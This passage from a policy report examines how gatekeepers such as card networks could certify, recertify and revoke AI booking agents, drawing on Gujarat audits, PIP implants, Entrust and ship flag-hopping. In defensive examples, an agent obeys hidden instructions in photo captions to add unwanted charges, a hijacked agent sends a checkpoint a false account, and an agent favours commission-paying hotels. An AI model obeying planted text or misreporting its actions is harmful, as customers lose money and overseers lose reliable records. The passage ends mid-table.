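The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required many of its more polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The formal safeguards were good. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a fresh licence every two years, no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report.

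*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment with the regulator. The researchers moved about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, to the new system and assigned each of these an auditor by lottery. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the result. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements during unannounced visits, called back-checks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were close to those from the back-checks.

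Under the old system the audits were almost useless. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, while back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. The low price also suggested that the audits were unreliable, since factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than proper measurements cost.

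The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator, and the share of readings within the limit did not clearly rise. The average depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping them lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

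Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported higher pollution at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore does not explain all of the improvement.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which is weaker evidence that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still attract customers, whatever the fee. If nobody repeated the measurements, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor.

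Gujarat's textile factories are very different from booking agents, and a certifier with an international reputation to protect may well be more careful than a small audit firm. But certifiers of AI normally work under the old arrangement, in which the customer chooses and pays the certifier, and accreditation usually doesn't change that.

### When the certifier checks the wrong thing

An honest certifier can still miss a fraud if it checks the wrong things. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with industrial-grade silicone. According to FDAnews, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP's implants before they came off the market in 2010.

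PIP's notified body was the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which had certified that the implants met safety rules. TÜV maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015), and it has always said that it could not have detected the fraud. A French appeals court disagreed in 2021. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the judges held that TÜV should have noticed an obvious mismatch between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made.

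A French court held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2015. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court left liability to national courts, which apply different rules (Taylor Wessing, 2017).

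The courts reached different results. The French appeals court that noticed the mismatch ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women. Three months later another French appeals court dismissed the claims of many other plaintiffs, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). German courts rejected every claim, in more than 240 decisions by the company's own count in *PIP breast implants* (2023). In November 2023, EuropaWire (2023) reported that proceedings in France might continue. A gatekeeper can't count on lawsuits this slow and unpredictable to keep certifiers careful.

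The case also shows why it matters what a certificate covers. A certificate for an AI management system, like the one for PIP's manufacturing, mainly covers procedures. Wayfare's operator could have excellent procedures on paper and show the certifier a well-behaved agent, but run a cheaper model for its customers.

A certifier can check whether an agent still runs on the tested model by making the kind of comparison that would have exposed PIP. If Wayfare makes 50,000 bookings a month, the operator's bills from the tested model's supplier should show enough usage for that many. If they show only enough for 5,000, another model is probably making the rest. The certifier can do this calculation in an afternoon, provided its contract lets it see the bills.

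### What to demand of a certifier

Gatekeepers that recognise a certifier can copy most of the Gujarat system. They should choose the certifier themselves, by lottery, from those that have passed a proficiency test and have no other business with the operator. Each operator would pay a standard fee into a common fund, which would pay the certifier the same amount whether the agent passed or failed. The fee has to cover the cost of an honest test, or certifiers will save money by running fewer cases. With a lottery, the operator may have to explain its system to a new certifier each time. Letting a certifier keep the same agent for two years before the next draw would reduce that work.

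An independent team should then back-check a random sample. Suppose a certifier assesses 50 agents a year and the team retests ten of them, with 100 new cases each. It is better to compare average scores, much as the researchers did in Gujarat, than to compare verdicts. If the certifier's average for the ten agents is more than about three points above the team's, the gap is probably not due to luck. Comparing verdicts would be unfair because an agent that handles 93% of cases safely still fails a retest 9% of the time. If all ten agents were that good, there would be a 61% chance of at least one failure.

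The retest sample has to include agents that the certifier failed, because some agents pass by luck, and their scores would tend to drop on a retest even if the certifier had been scrupulous. The retesting team also needs the exact version that the certifier tested, so the operator should have to keep a copy.

Each certifier should publish how many agents it assessed, how many it failed and how the scores were spread. These figures are comparable because the lottery gives every certifier a similar mix of agents. If 30% of all agents fail but one certifier fails only 2 of its 40, the odds of that happening by chance are about one in 10,000. A cluster of scores just above the pass mark would also be a warning, like the cluster of readings just under the legal limit in Gujarat. A certifier might fail good agents to look strict, but the back-checks would expose that too. Certifiers should not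 have to publish the attacks they use, because operators could then prepare for them.

Finally, the gatekeeper must be able to delist a certifier, meaning refuse any new certificates from it. Gujarat's regulator already had a similar power, but the old system gave it no reliable measurements to act on. The gatekeeper's contract with the certifier should allow immediate suspension, as in the procedure for two payment networks. The gatekeeper should also keep at least two other certifiers on its list. If a network depends on a single certifier, it can't delist that certifier without shutting out new agents, so the certifier has less reason to fear being delisted.

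## Keeping certificates current when agents change

Even a careful certifier can vouch only for the agent it tested. Suppose a certifier passes Wayfare on 2 March and Wayfare's operator switches the agent to a new model on 20 March. When Wayfare books Ana's trip in April, its certificate still has months to run, but nobody has tested it with the new model.

An agent's parts can change separately. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, which stays the same until someone retrains it, from the configuration around it, which includes the operator's standing instructions, the tools the agent may use and the credentials it holds. Wayfare's operator could tell it to prefer hotels with free breakfast, connect it to a railway's booking system, or let it spend €5,000 on a trip instead of €900. The new instruction would change which hotels it picks, the railway connection would give attackers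 another place to plant hidden text, and the higher limit would let a mistake cost more.

Some changes come from outside the operator. Many operators rent their model from an AI company, which may update or retire it. Criminals also invent new attacks, so a security test can go out of date even if Wayfare hasn't changed.

### Which changes need a new test

Few operators could afford a full retest after every change, though it would be the safest rule. If Wayfare's operator replaced the model four times, added three tools and edited the instructions 40 times in one year, it would need 47 full assessments. At $40,000 each, they would cost $1.88 million for a single gatekeeper. A cheaper rule matches the test to what the change could affect.

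| Change | What the operator has to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in confirmation emails | Record it in a log that the certifier can inspect | It does not affect purchases |
| New instruction about which hotels to prefer | Notify the certifier the same day | It affects choices, so the certifier may want to test it |
| New tool, such as a railway's booking system | Pass a partial retest before launch | Attackers gain a new route, and nobody has tested rail bookings |
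| Higher spending limit | Pass a partial retest and get each gatekeeper's consent | An error rate that was tolerable at €900 may not be at €5,000 |
| New model, or a new version from the supplier | Get a new certificate | It could change every decision Wayfare makes |
| Sale of the business | Pass new checks on identity and on who holds the keys | The software may be the same, but different people control it |
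| New kind of attack, with no change to Wayfare | Pass a partial retest by a date the certifier sets | The old test did not include the attack |

If a partial retest costs $8,000 and handling a notice costs $100, the 47 changes would now cost $188,000, a tenth of the original bill. Most of that pays for the four new models.

The saving comes with weaker evidence. If 60 test bookings through the railway tool all succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, as with the 60 retests in the trial between two networks. A gatekeeper could accept that risk for a while by capping rail bookings at 1,000 a month, which would keep the expected number of spoiled trips below about 50 a month.

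Small edits also add up. An operator could keep the same model all year and still have a very different agent after 40 new instructions. The certificate should therefore expire after six months, even if no single change was large enough to require a new one.

The operator knows best what it has changed, but it has a reason to call a new model a bug fix. A digital fingerprint shows that the software has changed but not how much, because correcting a spelling alters it just as replacing the model does. The operator should sign a log entry explaining each new fingerprint, and the certifier should check a random sample of the entries. A fingerprint with no entry would be grounds for suspending the certificate. An operator that rents its model usually can't fingerprint it, so it needs a contract in which the supplier promises a fixed version and gives notice before changing it.

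The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. A system that keeps learning doesn't need one for changes that its provider planned and documented for the original assessment. Wayfare's operator could likewise agree on some changes with the certifier in advance, such as adding hotels in a new city.

Urgent security fixes need an exception, because waiting for a new certificate would leave customers exposed to the fault. If Wayfare's operator discovers that the agent obeys text hidden in photo captions, the operator should install a fix at once, tell the certifier the same day and have the agent retested within a week.

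### What one gatekeeper has to send another

A second network can rely on Wayfare's certificate only if it receives enough information to apply its own rules. The certifier should sign the record so that nobody can alter it in transit. The entries in this example are invented.

| Field | Wayfare's record | What the second network does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Legal name, company number, contact for incidents | Finds out who answers for the agent |
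| Agent version | Version 4.2, fingerprint, model supplier, list of tools | Checks that this is the version asking for admission |
| Claims covered | Security against hidden instructions; behaviour in flight and hotel bookings | Sees that rail bookings are not covered |
| Certifier and requirements | Name, accreditation, edition of the test rules | Looks for the certifier on its own list |
| Test date and results | 16–27 February; 500 attacks, none succeeded; 300 bookings, no serious error | Compares the results with its own pass mark |
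| Limits | Up to €900 a trip, customers in two countries | Refuses payments outside them |
| Expiry | 2 September | Stops relying on the certificate after that date |
| Current status | Where to check whether the certificate is valid, suspended or revoked | Checks before relying on it |

The status entry shows where to check a certificate's current status, because a copy marked "valid" would stay that way after the certifier had revoked the original. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) similarly distinguishes a mandate's document from its state. The document, which sets out who may act and within what limits, is fixed when someone issues it, and gatekeepers can keep a copy. The state, such as how much of a spending limit remains or whether someone has revoked the mandate, can change between any two payments.

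### A credential that leads back to a company

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs a worldwide system of codes for identifying companies and other organisations, overseen by public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions. Companies can already use a digital version of the code, the vLEI, to prove their identity and their officers' roles. The working paper proposes adding an Agent Mandate Credential, which would link an agent to a company through a chain of signatures.

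In GLEIF's example, the chain starts with a credential that identifies the company. A second credential identifies its chief financial officer, who issues a mandate to the company's treasury agent. The mandate states what the agent may do, how much it may spend, whom it may pay and how long its authority lasts. To exchange currency, the agent sends the whole chain to a payment provider with its instruction. Before paying, the provider checks the signatures and confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate and that the transaction is within the mandate's limits.

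The company can issue and revoke these mandates itself. GLEIF considers this important because companies may run groups of short-lived agents, and an outside issuer could not keep up with every change.

The proposal would mainly help Wayfare with identity. All six gatekeepers could trace the agent to the same operator without each collecting the company documents again. Ana is a consumer with no company code, so her permission for the Vienna trip would still need one of the payment industry's mandate formats.

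GLEIF prefers that the organisation using an agent issue the credentials describing the agent's configuration. These credentials are self-declarations, so a gatekeeper would still want an outside certifier's record attached to the chain. The gatekeeper would also need proof that the agent making a payment is running the configuration in the credential, which GLEIF lists as an unsolved problem.

The working paper is not GLEIF's official position, and much of the design is unfinished. Nobody has yet defined the credential's exact format or a standard way for payment providers to check it. GLEIF also leaves open whether an agent may pass part of its authority to another.

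### One certificate from issue to revocation

Suppose that two card networks each handle half of Wayfare's bookings and accept certificates from the same certifier. The dates and figures below are hypothetical.

1. **2 March.** The certifier signs the record for version 4.2 and enters it in a public log. The first network admits Wayfare.
2. **9 March.** The operator applies to the second network, which checks the signature, the certifier and the fingerprint. It accepts the security result, compares the behaviour results with its own pass mark and admits Wayfare too.
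3. **14 May.** The operator adds the railway tool. Wayfare passes a partial retest, and the certifier sends both networks a new record for version 4.3.
4. **20 June, 9:00.** Customers complain about €240 "protection packages" they never asked for. The first network blocks Wayfare and alerts the certifier.
5. **20 June, 11:00.** The certifier reproduces the fault, which is that Wayfare obeys instructions in photo captions. It suspends the certificate, a step it can reverse if the operator fixes the problem.
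6. **21 June, 11:00.** The second network makes its daily check of the certifier's list, finds the suspension and blocks Wayfare.
7. **24 June.** The operator's fix fails the retest, so the certifier revokes the certificate. The operator will need a new one for the next version.

We can estimate the damage from a slow revocation by multiplying the number of transactions per hour by the hours until every gatekeeper knows about it. Wayfare makes 50,000 bookings a month, or about 69 an hour. We assume that 2% of bookings involve a page with the hidden instructions and that each of those bookings costs the customer €240.

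| Time until every gatekeeper knows | Bookings in that time | Customers affected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 11,667 | 233 | €56,000 |
| One day | 1,667 | 33 | €8,000 |
| One hour | 69 | 1 or 2 | €333 |
| Five minutes | 6 | Probably none | €28 |

This is a worst case, because some gatekeepers learn sooner than others. On 20 June the first network had already blocked Wayfare, so the day's delay exposed only the second network's half of the bookings, about 830. A shopping agent that made 100,000 purchases an hour would make 2.4 million in a day, so a daily check would be too slow for it.

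Delays before the suspension matter too. If the packages had begun three days before anyone complained, Wayfare would have made another 5,000 bookings. The first network could have shortened the total delay by warning the second at 9:00, without waiting for the certifier to confirm the fault. An honest operator can switch its agent off within minutes, so revocation matters most when the operator is slow, dishonest or no longer in control of its keys.

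Checking the status afresh at every payment would remove most of the delay, but it can be expensive. GLEIF considers an example of about 28 million consumer purchases a day, each with a chain of four credentials. A computer that already holds recent information about the issuers and revocations can check a chain in about a millisecond, so one server could handle the whole day's purchases. Fetching everything afresh takes several seconds per chain and would need thousands of servers. GLEIF expects real systems to fall in between, and wants designers to decide openly how old the information may be and who bears the loss if it is out of date.

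A list of revoked agent certificates should be much easier to keep current, because there are far fewer agents than purchases. With a few thousand certified agents, each network could download the whole list every five minutes and accept urgent warnings between downloads. If the list became unavailable, the network could keep accepting small payments for an hour but refuse large ones. A customer might then have to wait to book a flight, but a fraudster could not profit much from knocking the list offline.

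### How browser makers removed Entrust

Website certificates are the closest working precedent for mutual recognition of agent certification. When Ana visits her bank's website, her browser checks a certificate that ties the site's address to a cryptographic key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. According to DigiCert, itself a certificate authority, authorities must follow common requirements from an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum, and browser makers receive regular audit reports about them. The browser makers also share a database of authorities, but each decides for itself which ones to trust, as they did with Entrust, a large American authority, in 2024.

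Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced on 27 June that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google later set the starting date at 12 November to coincide with a Chrome release. Apple's cut-off followed a few days later. Wilson's post to Mozilla's security mailing list, *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (2024), explained that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had chosen 30 November as the last acceptable date of issue.

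The reasons concerned Entrust's reliability more than any single disaster. Mozilla had compiled a list of Entrust's errors and asked for a plan to correct them by 7 June. One entry, which Wilson included in the request, concerned 395 certificates that gave a large international organisation's state or province as "NA". That mistake would be of little use to a thief, but Entrust had promised to improve before, and Wilson found its new promises "not meaningfully different from the previous commitments in 2020", according to Candid.Technology's *Mozilla to stop trusting Entrust's TLS certificates*. Google likewise cited six years of compliance failures, broken commitments and no measurable progress.

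Gmail was making its own assessment, even though it belongs to the same company as Chrome. Julien Duplant of Gmail's security team said so in the discussion *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (2024), after someone asked about the Entrust certificates that let companies show their logos in email.

All three browser makers let existing certificates expire instead of cancelling them. SSLMate's *Entrust distrust more disruptive than intended* describes this as a way to retire a certificate authority that falls short of the standards but isn't immediately dangerous. Browsers rejected any certificate valid for more than 398 days, so even one that Entrust issued on Mozilla's last acceptable day would expire by early January 2026. SSLMate thinks a limit on expiry dates would have worked better than one on issue dates, which an authority can falsify. Chrome partly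 avoided that problem by using the timestamp from a public certificate log.

Cloudflare's *Entrust distrust by major browsers* reports that Entrust kept serving its customers through an agreement with SSL.com, an authority that browsers still trusted. Entrust would vet the applicants and SSL.com would issue the certificates. Mozilla supported the arrangement.

Gatekeepers for agents could copy the shared audits, the public list of incidents and the gradual removal. They would also need a faster procedure for a certifier whose mistakes are dangerous. If a certifier had been passing agents without testing them for hidden instructions, 398 days would be too long to wait, and the networks should suspend the affected certificates at once and give honest operators priority for retests.

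Separate decisions do make things harder for the companies that depend on them. A website with Entrust certificates faced three cut-off dates and in practice had to meet the earliest. Wayfare's operator would be in the same position if its gatekeepers dropped a certifier on different days. Certifying websites is also easier than certifying agents, because a certificate for Ana's bank establishes who controls the address and doesn't cover how the bank behaves.

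### When a state tells browsers whom to trust

The EU's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identity and related services, limits browser makers' freedom to decide which website certificates to recognise. It provides for "qualified" certificates that name the organisation behind a site, issued by authorities that member states approve and supervise. Article 45, as amended in 2024, requires browsers to recognise these certificates and display the organisation's name in a user-friendly way. It also rules out mandatory requirements for the certificates beyond those in the regulation.

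Supporters of the rule wanted people to see who was behind a website. They also objected to a few mostly American companies deciding which European authorities could do business.

Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers opposed the draft in November 2023. They pointed out that a certificate authority can vouch for any website, so a government that pressured one could obtain a false certificate for a site such as a newspaper's and read its visitors' traffic. Browser makers normally respond to such abuse by removing the authority from their trusted lists. They did this within days in 2011, after hackers used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to create false certificates that helped someone spy on Gmail users in Iran. The critics feared that the new rule would forbid such removals.

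The final law addresses part of the objection. Its preamble leaves browser makers free to choose how they secure connections, so a browser can use a certificate from its own trusted list for encryption and a qualified certificate only to display the organisation's name. A browser maker may also take precautions against particular certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. It must then notify the European Commission and the national supervisor, among others. If the supervisor investigates and does not withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

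Google and Mozilla acted against Entrust because of a long record of small failures and broken promises. It is doubtful whether such a record would count as a substantiated concern about a breach under Article 45, so a browser maker that lost confidence in a qualified authority might have to persuade the supervisor to act.

A state could make a similar rule for agents by requiring card networks to recognise certificates from state-approved certifiers. This would be reasonable for the identity of Wayfare's operator, because a network would gain little by checking it again. For security, the network should still be able to block the agent immediately and explain afterwards. The law should let it act on a certifier's poor record as well as on a proven breach.

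### Checking each action before it happens

Singapore is working on a safeguard that depends less on the agent staying the same. On 3 July 2026 the country's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with banks and payment companies. It proposes a checkpoint between an agent's decision to act and the action itself.

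Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the checkpoint's four components. Suppose Ana's wallet provider has installed such a checkpoint and Wayfare tries to pay for a hotel room.

1. Wayfare submits a record of what it intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. The agent identity component matches Wayfare to an entry in a register before anything else happens.
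2. The controls repository supplies the rules that apply, which may come from the law, the wallet provider's policies and Ana's mandate.
3. The disposition engine compares the payment with the rules. It can refuse the payment, send it to a person for review, let it through, or let it through and flag it for monitoring.
4. The audit log keeps a record of the decision that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

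According to Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, the engine considers how reversible the action is, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. The log includes the rules applied, the reason for the outcome and the time each stage took. Boksic's employer sells software for monitoring this kind of traffic, so his claim that institutions need such software first is partly a sales pitch, but he quotes the white paper in detail.

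The checkpoint could enforce the same item limits as Verifiable Intent, so it might stop the €240 "protection package". It would catch the hotel in Vienna, Virginia, only if a rule compared the hotel's country with the one in her mandate, or if the engine flagged the booking as unusual enough for human review.

A hijacked agent might also misreport its actions to the checkpoint. According to Boksic, the white paper itself warns of hidden instructions that make an agent submit a false but consistent account. This risk depends partly on how the checkpoint is installed. Fintech News Singapore describes two options, in which either the agent produces the record or a gateway intercepts the agent's requests to other systems. A gateway can detect that Wayfare is about to pay €890, whatever reason Wayfare gives for the payment.

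SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie (2026) says it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not predict future guidance. Another law firm, Charltons Quantum, still advises companies to expect questions about SAFR in inspections, because earlier MAS frameworks also began as voluntary work with industry (*MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards*). MAS has separately issued guidelines that hold financial institutions accountable for AI in their services even when another company provides it (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). A wallet provider in Singapore therefore can't expect to pass its responsibility to a certifier.

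On 19 November MAS announced a second phase, which will develop a common know-your-agent protocol. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that the protocol will give financial institutions information on who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is. Each institution will then decide what to let the agent do. A certifier's test is an obvious source for the information on reliability.

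### What run-time checks can replace

Checkpoints can replace much of the testing of whether an agent stays within its mandate. If the wallet blocks every payment above Ana's limit, it hardly matters whether Wayfare adds up prices correctly. Checkpoints can also use facts that no certificate could contain, such as a change made to a sanctions list that morning. GLEIF therefore wants credentials to hold the stable facts about an agent's authority, and run-time checks to handle changing conditions.

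Registers can't replace the identity check. A register can show that Wayfare is listed, but somebody had to examine the operator before adding it.

For security and behaviour, a checkpoint reduces the damage but doesn't show how good the agent is. If 1% of Wayfare's 50,000 monthly bookings were wrong and the checkpoint stopped 80% of those, it would prevent 400 spoiled trips a month and let 100 through. If it also stopped 2% of the good bookings, people would have to review 1,390 cases a month, only 400 of them real errors, which would take about 116 hours at five minutes each. With a worse agent, reviewers would have more to do and more errors would get past them, so the wallet provider still has a reason to test Wayfare before admitting it.

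Some bad behaviour can't be detected from a single booking. Wayfare may keep choosing hotels that pay it commission, even though each room is in the right city and within the customer's budget. A certifier could find the pattern by giving Wayfare hundreds of similar requests and changing only the commission. Analysing thousands of audit log entries together could also help.

The checkpoint needs its own test, in which a certifier sends it forbidden payments and counts how many it stops. The result should stay valid longer than Wayfare's own test result, because the wallet provider doesn't have to change its rules whenever the operator changes the model. Gatekeepers could then relax the most expensive requirement for operators, which is getting a new certificate for every new model. If the checkpoint has been tested, a new model could start work after a partial retest, with a spending limit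 of perhaps €300 a trip, and have a month to pass the full retest.

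## Preventing a drift to the easiest certificate

An operator that needs a new certificate several times a year will soon learn which certifier is easiest to satisfy. If every gatekeeper accepts every certifier, the operator has a reason to choose the easiest one. This practice, certificate shopping, can happen even when all gatekeepers have the same rules.

Gatekeepers can also weaken the rules. To get everyone to sign, they may settle on a requirement that the least demanding of them can accept. Even an honest and competent certifier would then pass agents that some gatekeepers would have refused. Better supervision of certifiers reduces the harm from shopping for a lenient one, but it doesn't strengthen a weak rule.

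### The arithmetic of shopping

Suppose three certifiers test for unsafe agents that obey hidden instructions on web pages. The strictest wrongly passes 2% of unsafe agents, the middle one 5% and the most lenient 20%. All figures in this example are assumed. A card network that accepts only the strictest certifier lets in 2% of unsafe agents. If it starts accepting all three, operators that know the certifiers' reputations will go to the most lenient one, and the network will let in 20%.

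An operator can also take a refused agent to the next certifier. If the certifiers' errors are independent, the probability that all three refuse the agent is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 74.5%, so it gets certified about 25.5% of the time.

The last column of the table assumes 1,000 applicants, of which one in twenty is unsafe.

| What the operator can do | Chance that an unsafe agent gets in | Unsafe agents admitted, out of 50 |
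|---|---|---|
| Use only the strictest certifier | 2% | 1 |
| Use one certifier drawn by lot | 9% | 4 or 5 |
| Choose one certifier | 20% | 10 |
| Try all three, whose errors overlap completely | 20% | 10 |
| Try all three, whose errors are independent | 25.5% | 13 |

When errors overlap completely, an agent that fools the strictest certifier also fools the other two, so trying all three succeeds no more often than trying the lenient certifier alone, which is 20% of the time. Overlap matters more when the certifiers are equally good. If each wrongly passed 5% of unsafe agents, trying all three would succeed 14.3% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 5% if they overlapped completely. Real certifiers probably fall in between, because they use some of the same published attacks but choose their own test cases.

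Now suppose certifiers must disclose refusals, and gatekeepers turn away any version of an agent that has failed once. The operator gets a single try, uses it on the lenient certifier and succeeds 20% of the time. Disclosure stops the repeated attempts but doesn't make the lenient certifier any stricter.

The strictest gatekeeper loses the most from shopping because its exposure rises at least tenfold. For a gatekeeper that already relied on the lenient certifier, exposure rises from 20% to 25.5% at worst. In the earlier cost example, accepting an outside certificate saved the operator $24,000 at each gatekeeper. If one agent in twenty is unsafe, the rise from 2% to 20% outweighs that saving when an unsafe agent does more than about $2.7 million of damage at the strict gatekeeper. The operator would keep the saving, while the gatekeeper and its customers would bear the loss.

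### Why an operator might choose a strict certifier

The analysis so far assumes that every certificate is worth the same to the operator. If gatekeepers trust some certificates more than others, a lenient certifier may be a poor choice. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the applicant, but its approval persuades more people. Lerner and Tirole (2006) study this trade-off in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, which covers anyone who needs an endorsement, such as an author or a company issuing securities.

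*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) gives a simple version of the model. A user's benefit from adopting a product is *a + b + c*, where *a* is the appeal everybody can see, *b* is the quality only the certifier can discover, and *c* is the value of any concessions the applicant makes. The applicant chooses a certifier and a concession, the certifier learns *b* and decides whether to approve, and users then decide whether to adopt. The certifier approves if *a + b + c + απ(c)* is at least zero, where *π(c)* is the applicant's profit and *α* is the weight the certifier gives to that profit, so a larger *α* means a friendlier certifier. Users know how friendly the certifier is, and adopt only if they expect to benefit on average from the products it approves.

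To apply this to Wayfare, let *b* be equally likely to take any value between −10 and 10, and let the gatekeeper be the user. If Wayfare is well known and *a* is 2, the gatekeeper will admit it even with a certificate from a certifier that passes everybody, because the average *b* is zero and the gatekeeper expects to gain 2. If Wayfare is unknown and *a* is −6, the gatekeeper will admit it only if the average *b* among approved agents is at least 6. Wayfare's operator then needs a certifier that approves only agents with a *b* of 2 or more, and Wayfare has a 40% chance of passing. A more lenient certifier might pass it 80% of the time, but the gatekeeper would ignore the certificate.

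Concessions can make up for some of the missing reputation. If the operator leaves a deposit to cover customers' losses, and the gatekeeper values it at 2, the gatekeeper will accept a more lenient certifier and the chance of passing rises to 60%.

Even the unknown operator looks for a certifier just strict enough to persuade the gatekeeper, rather than the strictest one. With *a* at −6 and no deposit, half the agents that this certifier approves leave the gatekeeper worse off. The other half make up for them on average, but that does little to help if the bad ones steal card numbers.

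The model also shows how mutual recognition can lead operators to shop for the easiest certifier. The unknown operator chooses a strict certifier because the gatekeeper can ignore a lenient one's certificate. If the gatekeeper promises to treat all certificates alike, the operator has no reason to take the harder test. A recognition agreement should therefore let gatekeepers weight certifiers differently, for example by setting higher spending limits for agents that passed a stricter test.

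Chiao and colleagues tested the model on nearly 60 organisations that set technical standards. As it predicts, organisations friendlier to a technology's owners demanded fewer concessions from them, such as free patent licences. Friendlier organisations also tended to work in more mature fields, and the researchers treated maturity as a sign that the technology was attractive. The link between friendliness and concessions was stronger in fields where owners had more organisations to choose from.

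These findings are correlations among organisations that had survived long enough to be studied, and evidence about patents may not apply to unsafe agents. Still, they suggest that reputation can limit shopping for the easiest certificate when users pay attention to who gave the endorsement. They also suggest watching the best-known operators, because they have the least need of a strict certificate.

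### Whether refusals should be public

Certifiers rarely publish refusals unless they are required to. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, point out that applicants choose the certifier and don't want anyone to know if they fail. Companies issuing securities could even pay a rating agency a "break-up fee" for a rating that the agency then kept private.

Making refusals public can discourage operators from trying for a strict certificate. Suppose a strict certificate is worth 100 to an operator, and a basic one is worth 60 if nobody suspects an earlier refusal but 20 if everyone knows of one. The operator has a 40% chance of passing the strict test and is sure to pass the basic one. Trying the strict test first and falling back on the basic one is worth 76 on average if nobody would suspect a refusal, but 52 if refusals are public. Going straight to the basic certificate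 is worth 60, so the operator would skip the strict test if refusals were public.

If refusals are secret and other operators apply only for the basic certificate, an operator who tries the strict test first gets 76 on average, compared with 60 for the basic certificate alone. So everybody tries the strict test. Gatekeepers then realise that anyone with a basic certificate must have failed it, so the basic certificate's value falls to 20 and operators average 52. If refusals are public, failing the strict test does too much harm to be worth the risk, so everybody applies only for the basic certificate and gets 60.

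Operators are better off with disclosure in this example, but gatekeepers know less. Under secrecy they could tell the best 40% of agents from the rest by their strict certificates, whereas under disclosure all the agents have the same basic one. Farhi and colleagues conclude that compulsory disclosure never hurts applicants as a group but has an uncertain effect on buyers. The case for compulsory disclosure is stronger if buyers don't suspect hidden refusals.

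The paper's main model assumes that repeating a test always gives the same answer and that every certifier detects the very worst products. Neither assumption holds for agents, since an unsafe one may pass on its third attempt by luck. Disclosure is therefore more useful for agents than the model implies, but it could still discourage operators from taking the strict test. Gatekeepers can reduce that risk by rewarding a pass on the strict test and by not holding one refusal against an operator permanently.

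### Ships that change flags

Shipping has faced a similar problem for decades. A merchant ship registers with a state and flies its flag. That state must ensure that the ship meets international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions, and it often authorises a private classification society to do the inspections. Ports in other countries normally accept the resulting certificates unless inspectors have clear grounds for doubt. Some states, known as open registries, accept ships with foreign owners, so an owner can compare states before choosing where to register.

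The share of ships flying a flag other than that of their owner's or operator's country rose from 21.6% in the 1970s to 67% in 2008, according to Luo, Fan and Li's *Flag Choice Behaviour in the World Merchant Fleet*. This growth doesn't prove that owners wanted lax inspections, because a foreign flag can also reduce taxes and crew costs.

Luo and colleagues examined the registrations of 48,477 ships and found mixed evidence that operators seek out lenient flags. They judged a ship's quality by whether a leading classification society had certified it. Operators from countries without an open registry tended to put their better ships under foreign flags, while operators from open-registry countries tended to do so with their poorer ones. The first group seemed to prefer flags with fewer port inspections and looser enforcement, but also flags with fewer lost ships.

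*Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (Cariou and Wolff, 2011) gives more direct evidence of shopping. In six years of inspection records for 7,500 ships, those in relatively bad condition were more likely to change both flag and classification society. Ships that had changed before were more likely to change again. Owners trying to avoid inspectors would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because ageing ships often get new owners, who may want a different flag for reasons unrelated to inspections.

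Countries have responded by inspecting foreign ships in their ports themselves. Under the Paris MoU agreement, the maritime authorities of 27 countries, nearly all European, share the results of these inspections. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found faults in 9,879 of them, detained the ship in 688, and banned 19 ships from the region's ports.

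The authorities also rank flags on white, grey and black lists, based on three years of detentions. The table shows some of the results for 2023 to 2025.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
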